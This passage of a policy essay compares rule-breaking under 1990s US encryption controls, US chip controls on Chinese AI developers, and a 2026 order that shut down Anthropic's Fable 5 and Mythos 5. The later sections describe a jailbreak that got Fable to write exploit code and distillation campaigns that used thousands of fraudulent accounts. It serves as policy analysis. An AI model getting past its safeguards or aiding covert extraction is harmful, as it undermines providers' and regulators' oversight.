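The comparison is also between a whole field that complied and one man who did not. Almost everyone else who could edit embryos obeyed the rule against implanting them. A larger field is more likely to contain at least one person who breaks a rule. Suppose that every laboratory has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. With 100 laboratories, the chance of at least one violation is about 5 percent. With 10,000 equally honest laboratories and the same rule, it is over 99 percent. The chance also grows the longer a rule stays in force. However well designed, the 1974 pause might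 have failed if thousands of laboratories had been able to do the experiments.

People who break rules out of ambition call for a different response from those who do so out of suspicion. Explaining the rule more fully would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, who seems to have understood it well enough to evade it. Denying credit to violators might deter someone like him, because a scientist who wants to be famous for an experiment eventually has to reveal it. This would work less well on AI companies, which could profit from a forbidden model for years without publishing how they trained it.

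## The fight over US encryption controls, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, software that one person could write at home and anyone could copy. Many programmers believed that officials were hiding their real aims, and they were right on one important point. Some also defied the rules, mostly in public and under their own names.

### Why encryption counted as a weapon

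Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (binary digits). If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at MIT cracked a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 computer that could have tested every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, testing every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years.

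American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages, so the government classed encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent study of the policy, gives two main purposes for the controls, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let officials examine and influence what companies were developing.

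Americans could make, sell and use any encryption within the United States. The export controls still affected them, because most companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops, but far more Americans used the version on the internet, which had only the weaker encryption that the company could export.

The licensing process gave applicants good reason to be suspicious. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons that the applicant was not allowed to know, and no independent body heard appeals. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but companies replied that there were many products they never submitted because officials had told them informally to expect a refusal. Some firms would criticise the system only in confidence, for fear of losing future licences. The National Research Council observed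 that people who do not trust a regulator are much more likely to see its judgments as arbitrary.

The State Department sometimes blocked exports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would have allowed, although companies commonly assumed that the NSA was behind every refusal. In one case the State Department held up an American bank's encryption for a branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

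### The release of PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In *The Early Roots of PGP*, he dates the idea to 1984, when he was campaigning against nuclear weapons and wanted to protect political groups and human rights work overseas.

A Senate bill prompted Zimmermann to publish PGP in 1991. The bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could read messages when the law allowed. *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) describes a race to release PGP before publishing such software became illegal. The resolution failed soon afterwards, following protests from industry and civil liberties groups, and the ban never came. Any proposal to restrict software faces this problem, because public debate gives developers time to release what the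 rule would cover.

PGP reached the internet on 6 June 1991. Within about a week, *Boulder Man Wants to Keep Out Hackers* (Danish, 1991), a local newspaper column, had named Zimmermann and his one-person company. Zimmermann told users not to take the program abroad, but foreigners could easily download it. Prosecutors investigated whether he had broken the arms export law and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By his account, the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not a neutral source, but the case did attract a lot of press coverage.

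### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded AT&T to replace its encryption with a chip designed by the NSA. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 1993) presented this "Clipper chip" as part of a voluntary programme.

The chip used strong encryption, with an 80-bit key, but the government kept a way to decrypt calls. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts and stored in separate databases. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain the two parts, combine them, decrypt the call's key and listen. Officials called this "key escrow".

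Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the Clipper chip's police access in 1994. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid block of data from which police could recover the key. But it checked the block only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but police could not recover the key from the block.

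NIST, the federal standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that by Blaze's own estimate the trick took 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely use a device without key escrow. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but in giving it NIST conceded the critics' main argument, that a voluntary system would not catch people who had something to hide.

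The government treated Blaze himself well. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him a device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish his results. He sent the agency a draft of his paper, which it took in good humour. Someone then leaked the draft to the New York Times, which reported the flaw on its front page. Blaze's managers at AT&T defended publication, even though the company was selling Clipper phones. In *Paper available via ftp*, Blaze (1994) then offered a draft to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and activists who opposed controls on encryption.

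### Books, disks and lawsuits

Opponents also tested the rules in ways that made them look absurd. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed working encryption programs. Officials allowed the book but not a disk containing the same code. Critics ridiculed the distinction by asking whether the government thought terrorists couldn't type, though it had some logic, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors.

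Zimmermann used the same loophole in 1995, when MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book that people could scan back into a computer. He applied for permission to export the book. Other protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts and joked that wearing one abroad would be arms smuggling. This was mild civil disobedience, since the protesters broke the rule openly, if at all, and invited officials to respond.

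Karn sued over the disk, and a federal court dismissed his case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, turn it into a program and discuss it at public meetings. In February 1995 he sued for the right to do so without a licence. He argued that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they let the government censor speech before publication. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss his suit and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

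Patel later ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional, and in 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Bernstein got most of what he wanted without a final ruling on whether the old controls had been lawful.

### How the controls loosened

Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. According to an archive kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, companies could now export medium-strength products, but only if they adopted key escrow within two years. Many critics considered this essentially the same policy as Clipper.

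The larger change began in September 1999, when Defence Secretary Cohen, Attorney General Reno and colleagues sent the president a new strategy, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (1999). Cohen and Reno led the departments with the most to lose from strong encryption. From January 2000 companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers, although many products still needed a technical review first.

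Zimmermann credits the spread of PGP, public protest and industry pressure for the change. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why key escrow failed, argues that the deciding factor was industry's warning that key escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. That seems more likely than a few activists forcing the change. Foreign competition was a real concern, since one American security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because it needed special hardware while software could encrypt messages at almost no cost.

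### What the cypherpunks believed

Timothy May, a founder of the cypherpunks, wanted much more than looser export rules. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1993) expected strong encryption to make the power of the state decline and perhaps "even collapse fairly abruptly". He had written the manifesto in 1988, three years before PGP and five before Clipper, so neither dispute can have given him these views. He accepted that many of the government's worries about crime and national security were valid, but disagreed about what mattered more.

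Eric Hughes, another founder, made a similar argument in a 1993 manifesto. He wrote that cypherpunks "deplore regulations on cryptography, for encryption is fundamentally a private act", a line quoted in an Elon University collection of early predictions about the internet. He also wrote that they didn't much care whether others approved of their software, since nobody could destroy it or shut down a widely dispersed system.

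The cypherpunks distrusted the government but were confident that they could beat it. May (1994), in *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the movement, claimed that 80 percent of Americans and 95 percent of "computer types" opposed Clipper. Whether or not the figures were right, he thought he was on the winning side. This confidence fits poorly with step two of the chain, in which a restriction makes developers suspicious by making them feel helpless.

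### The suspicion that proved right

Critics had said from the start that Clipper would work only if the government outlawed the alternatives. But in May 1994 a senior Justice Department official told the Senate that the government had "absolutely no intention of mandating private use of a particular kind of cryptography".

In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center published documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (EPIC, 1995). They included a briefing that the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had sent to the National Security Council in February 1993, two months before the White House announced its voluntary programme. The agencies wrote that technical solutions would work only if they were built into all encryption products, and that this required legislation.

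The critics had therefore correctly inferred what the agencies privately thought, mostly from the logic of the scheme and without leaked evidence. A regulator who had dismissed them as paranoid would have been wrong, and would have looked worse once the documents came out.

But the documents show less than some activists claimed. EFF says in its archive that they prove the administration was lying about its intentions. They record a recommendation from three agencies, not a decision by the president, and no ban on other encryption ever became law. The White House had also avoided a firm promise in 1993, calling legal restrictions a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. The Senate testimony is harder to excuse, because the Justice Department had helped write the briefing. Its officials may have changed their minds or lost the argument by 1994, but the public had no way of knowing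 that.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption products and influence the standards they used. Two years earlier Blaze had considered whether AES, the standard American cipher, was part of an elaborate conspiracy, and concluded that the truth was probably "far less exciting". He seems to have been right about AES, since the leaks did not show that the NSA could break it, but people who had suspected the agency of secretly weakening other products were also right. Most of the work in the documents dates from after 2000, so it doesn't prove what the agency was doing in the early 1990s, but it suggests that government efforts to weaken encryption continued after opponents of Clipper won the public argument.

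### Claims that went too far

Many people outside government believed that the NSA must be able to break any encryption it allowed companies to export. This was plainly true of 40-bit keys, which a student could break, but it was a bad argument as a general rule. The National Research Council noted that this reasoning would make any agreement on export standards impossible, because people would take the government's approval of a product as proof that it was unsafe. The rules of 2000 allowed exports of very strong encryption, and no public evidence has shown that the NSA can break all of it.

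Zimmermann also stretched some of his evidence. *Why I Wrote PGP* discusses an FBI plan for phone companies to build enough capacity to tap 1 percent of all calls in major cities at once. Zimmermann concluded that the only plausible use for that capacity was a huge system of computers listening for keywords. The FBI said it was planning for future needs, and an agency can ask for more capacity than it intends to use. But Zimmermann had reason to be wary of the FBI, which had tapped Martin Luther King's phone and spied on the civil rights movement.

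Most of the dispute rested on public information. Officials openly wanted to keep their ability to read messages, and privacy activists thought this would do too much harm. In 1994 the FBI's director said publicly that he would seek legislation if encryption defeated wiretaps. Someone who had read only official statements could have opposed the policy as strongly as May did.

### Why was the defiance so open?

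Secrecy would have defeated the purpose of PGP. An email encryption program is useful only if other people have it, and careful users want to read the source code before they trust it.

Publishing in the United States was also at least arguably legal. Once thousands of people had copies, punishing Zimmermann would not have brought them back, and prosecutors would have had to explain to a jury why giving away a privacy program counted as arms dealing.

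The courts cannot explain why Zimmermann published PGP openly, because he did so four years before Bernstein sued. They may explain why later opponents kept to lawsuits and printed books. Industry probably mattered more, since a programmer who disliked the rules could see large companies lobbying against them. In 1996 the National Research Council also recommended that the government relax the rules and explain its decisions better. Thirteen of its committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, which undercut the claim that critics would agree with the government if they knew the secrets.

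The open defiance still involved some concealment. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, admits that he had always wanted PGP to spread around the world but could not say so during the investigation, because it would have helped to prove intent. He also left Hal Finney, an American who had worked on the program, out of his 1994 preface to protect him from prosecutors. Others may have exported encryption secretly, but they would have left few records, so historians can find open defiance more easily.

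### How far the comparison goes

PGP ran on ordinary home computers, including the Amiga and the Atari. Almost any competent programmer therefore had the means to act, which is step five of the chain, whereas a developer of frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips. A closer parallel to PGP is an AI model that has already been released, because people can copy it just as easily. This parallel comes up again in the dispute over restricting open-weight models.

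The controls had more effect than the story of PGP suggests. The National Research Council found that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, mainly because large American companies obeyed them and put weak encryption in popular products. Officials cared less about a few copies of a good program than about millions of people using one. Controls like these can work even if some people defy them, but a ban on an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon could not, because a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough.

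The spread of encryption also did less harm to policing than officials had feared. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which found that investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had found other ways to get messages, such as taking them from the computers at either end. Those figures leave out intelligence work abroad, where the losses may have been greater and would be secret. But encryption also protects banks, businesses and the government's own messages, so its spread made many people safer. The cypherpunks turned out to be mostly right about encryption, but that is no evidence that people who make the same arguments about advanced AI are right about its dangers.

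## US chip controls and Chinese AI developers

Unlike PGP, which anyone could copy, Nvidia's chips can only be made in extremely advanced factories. Since October 2022, the US government has used this bottleneck to make it harder for Chinese companies to train the most powerful AI models. These companies fit the description of an excluded developer better than anyone in the historical cases. They are restricted because of their nationality while their American competitors continue working, and the largest Chinese companies have the money and staff to act on a grievance.

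### Four years of restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022, requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS said China was using such computing power to modernise its military and monitor its citizens. A year later it tightened the rules and put 13 Chinese entities involved in chip development on its restricted list, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to the overseas sites of companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

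The United States then tightened its controls and later loosened them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes its aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell China two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It had previously presumed it would refuse such applications. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 percent tariff and a volume limit among the conditions. The Federal Register text also requires civilian use and checks on who uses the chips remotely.

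American AI companies added restrictions of their own. OpenAI blocked access from China to its models in July 2024. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help the military or to train competing models.

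The newest government rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been using them over the internet, in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 above which a pause seems enforceable, on the estimate given earlier. The rule treats data centres that operate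 as a unit as a single data centre.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sent there may end up in China. However, the rule exempts many American companies operating in those countries.

### The distillation accusations

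Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the large American laboratories forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Particle News gives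 the breakdown as over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and about 150,000 for DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). ThePrint reports that by September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from about 3,500 accounts. At the peak, each account averaged roughly one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night. That pace indicates that software ran the accounts, but it doesn't show how the answers were used. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

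The US government made similar accusations. A White House memo in April described industrial-scale copying, and a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of distilling Fable, one of the Anthropic models affected by a US government order the month before (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*).

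Outside researchers objected that Kratsios had offered no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one illicit distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with his claim. A company that trained on Fable's answers could still owe most of its success to its own engineers.

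The accused companies have said little in public, but the Chinese government has denied the accusations. Alibaba did not respond to a Chinese state newspaper in June, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters in November. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking any evidence and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Both claims could be true, but the second matters mainly if the first is wrong. The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which is weak evidence of innocence because copying is one way to keep up.

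The American accusation is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, but it rests on better evidence than most. Particle News lists matching internet addresses, account data and other technical traces. Most of this evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, however, so outsiders have to trust a competitor's reading of it. Some accounts also go further than the evidence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is subtitled "China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities", but Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government.

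### Policy, pretext or plot

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

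American officials have said much the same about their aims. In 2021 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said slowing China's rate of innovation would require working with Europe. Shortly before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the policy as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for civilian as well as military AI. US officials reject words such as "blockade" and say they restrict only a narrow range of technology. Still, a Chinese founder who complains of containment can cite their public speeches.

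Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai quote the promises of broad access and fair competition in the White House's April memo, and conclude that Washington wants to keep both in line with American interests. Their conclusion may be uncharitable, but readers can check it against the memo.

A stronger claim is that security is only an excuse. In June a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that the United States had abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). This alleges a hidden motive, though not necessarily a secret meeting. The claim has some indirect support: if H200 chips in China are dangerous, a 25 percent tariff does not make them safer, and the exemption in the November rule helps American cloud companies compete in Asia. But the January rule also required civilian use, and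 BIS may find American companies easier to monitor. Officials probably want both security and a commercial lead.

| Claim | Does it allege secrecy? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wants to slow Chinese AI | No | Statements by US officials and the terms of the rules |
| Security is a pretext for protecting American companies | Yes, about the motive | Indirect, such as the tariff and the exemption |
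| American laboratories and officials jointly invented the distillation accusations | Yes, about a deception | None |

On present evidence, only the last of these would be a conspiratorial explanation. The Commerce Ministry came close to it in July when it spoke of "baseless excuses to smear Chinese enterprises", but it did not describe a joint scheme.

The clearest Chinese suspicion of a hidden plot concerned the chips themselves. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had secret functions that could track it or shut it off. Nvidia denied this. US lawmakers had openly proposed making exported chips report their location, which gave the suspicion some basis. After summoning Nvidia, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. If they believed the allegation, it led them to use less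 American technology rather than acquire it illegally. The allegation also helped Chinese chipmakers, so the authorities had a reason to make it whether or not they believed it.

### What the developers say

Official statements serve diplomatic purposes and don't show what engineers believe. The founders and engineers who have spoken publicly mostly talk about a shortage of chips and computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2026 Moonshot wrote on social media that it was acutely short of computing power and asked more suppliers to come forward, according to MLex (2026).

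Justin Lin, speaking as the leader of model development for Alibaba's Qwen, estimated a 20 percent or lower chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Lin described Chinese companies as "stretched thin" by serving existing customers (Whalesbook's *China AI Lag Widens on US Chip Sanctions, Developers Warn*). Lin attributed the low odds to a lack of chips and money.

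Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, was more hostile. Interviewed by Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, he attributed Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called it an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His complaint is that Anthropic is using its political influence against rivals. It has a factual basis, since Anthropic did ask for senators' attention in a letter, but Anthropic could be self-interested and still be right about Alibaba.

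These statements are a small and filtered sample. Executives who need Beijing's goodwill and foreign customers' trust have reason to avoid making wild accusations in public.

### Responses to the shortage

Chinese developers have turned partly to domestic chips. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, ran on Huawei processors, according to the newsletter Memorandum. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a model, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

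Chinese developers have also learned to get more from limited computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The company said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. According to The Decoder, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited Kimi K3 to a small, very talented team that made up for much of its lack of computing power. Patel added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which made part of the controls pointless.

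Rented Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to KIberblick, which cites The Information. Politicians in Washington treated remote access as a gap in the law, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close it. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful. A company that rented chips before November 2026 may therefore have been using a loophole or breaking a rule, and only breaking a rule could count as rogue development.

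Some people plainly broke the law. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had disrupted a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for serious research but only half of the 10,000 mentioned earlier. The defendants were traders, who could profit from the price difference whatever they thought of American policy.

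The restrictions seem to slow development. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and the rule is only two weeks old.

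The people who have to comply with that rule are mostly suppliers and data centre owners, whose only stake in Chinese AI is commercial. Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times. Their cooperation reduces the developers' means at step five but doesn't change anyone's opinion of the US government.

### Does suspicion explain anything?

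If self-interest drives evasion, developers should respond to obstacles and opportunities, as Moonshot appears to have done. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the company began distilling models from Google and Meta when OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A source familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes. This fits self-interest better than revenge, since a company that wanted revenge on its accusers would have had less reason to switch.

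Distillation can also be explained without exclusion. If the Chinese Commerce Ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models, then developers who haven't been excluded do it too. The technique saves money for any developer who is behind. The Chinese state's desire for military strength and for an industry that Washington cannot shut down is enough to explain its support for domestic chips.

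The psychological account should also apply well to China. Perceived discrimination correlates strongly with conspiracy belief, and the US rules do treat companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. Chinese officials also call such measures discriminatory. Asked about reports that a Chinese university had bought restricted Nvidia chips, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said she did not know the details but objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds" (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). Yet Chinese developers' public statements show little sign of belief in a conspiracy, and no such belief is needed to explain anything they are known or alleged to have done.

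Engineers at these companies may still hold the belief. Nobody has surveyed them, and a belief can matter without being the main cause. Like the KGB officer who briefed Alibek, a manager in Beijing could tell a reluctant engineer that the Americans are trying to cripple Chinese AI and that their terms of service therefore deserve no respect. But this manager could support the claim by quoting Sullivan and Raimondo, so a campaign against misinformation would have no effect.

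### More secretive or more open?

Exclusion has probably made these companies more secretive about how they obtain chips and training data. A ban on Chinese-owned customers means a company such as Moonshot has to disguise any direct use of Claude, even for work that Anthropic would allow an American customer to do. According to a caption in The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. A company can have ordinary business reasons for using an intermediary, but the arrangement also makes the final user harder to identify. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand, so disclosing where it trained Kimi K3 could help the US government impose sanctions.

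The same companies are unusually open with their finished models. The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) cites a US government report that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing world-leading open-weight models. DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei chips.

The chip shortage may be one reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. TrendForce, a market research firm, argues that a lack of hardware weakens Chinese laboratories' ability to serve users around the world directly. If a company releases its model, customers can run it on their own chips. Developers also have other reasons to release models. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that keeping models closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing them earns respect and attracts talented people. Meta also released open-weight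 models, although its chip supply had not been cut off.

Comparing the companies before and after the controls would help separate these causes, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, after the first controls. American laboratories, which the controls don't restrict, also keep much of their training data secret, so some of the Chinese companies' secrecy is probably normal for the industry.

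## The June 2026 order that shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The US government had ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. The government's reasons emerged over the following days, mostly through unnamed sources and a leaked letter, and people spent the first weekend guessing. Anthropic's customers had much less information than Chinese developers, who could explain the chip controls by quoting years of American speeches and published rules.

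### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

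Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

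An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said instead that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both accounts could be accurate, since the administration could have counted a request for evidence as a refusal. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

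### The legal basis

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out two grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

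American export law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had no end date and would last until the Commerce Department replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Nobody had used these powers this way before. Fable's customers send questions over the internet and never receive the model itself. The department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that this kind of remote use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation on military intelligence is limited to particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner.

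A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, and asked whether he planned similar orders for other developers (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, said the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that the jailbreak mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

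On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's report had led to the order, and said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

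This is good evidence that what Amazon found was harmless, though Anthropic chose and ran the comparison itself. It doesn't completely resolve the government's concern, because the technique did get past a safeguard, and officials could reasonably wonder what else it might unlock. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Fable's documentation recorded a more substantial jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute. But if officials wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak, no company could have supplied one.

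Anthropic's complaint was essentially about procedural fairness. It did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted officials to use that power through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not meet that standard.

### How access returned

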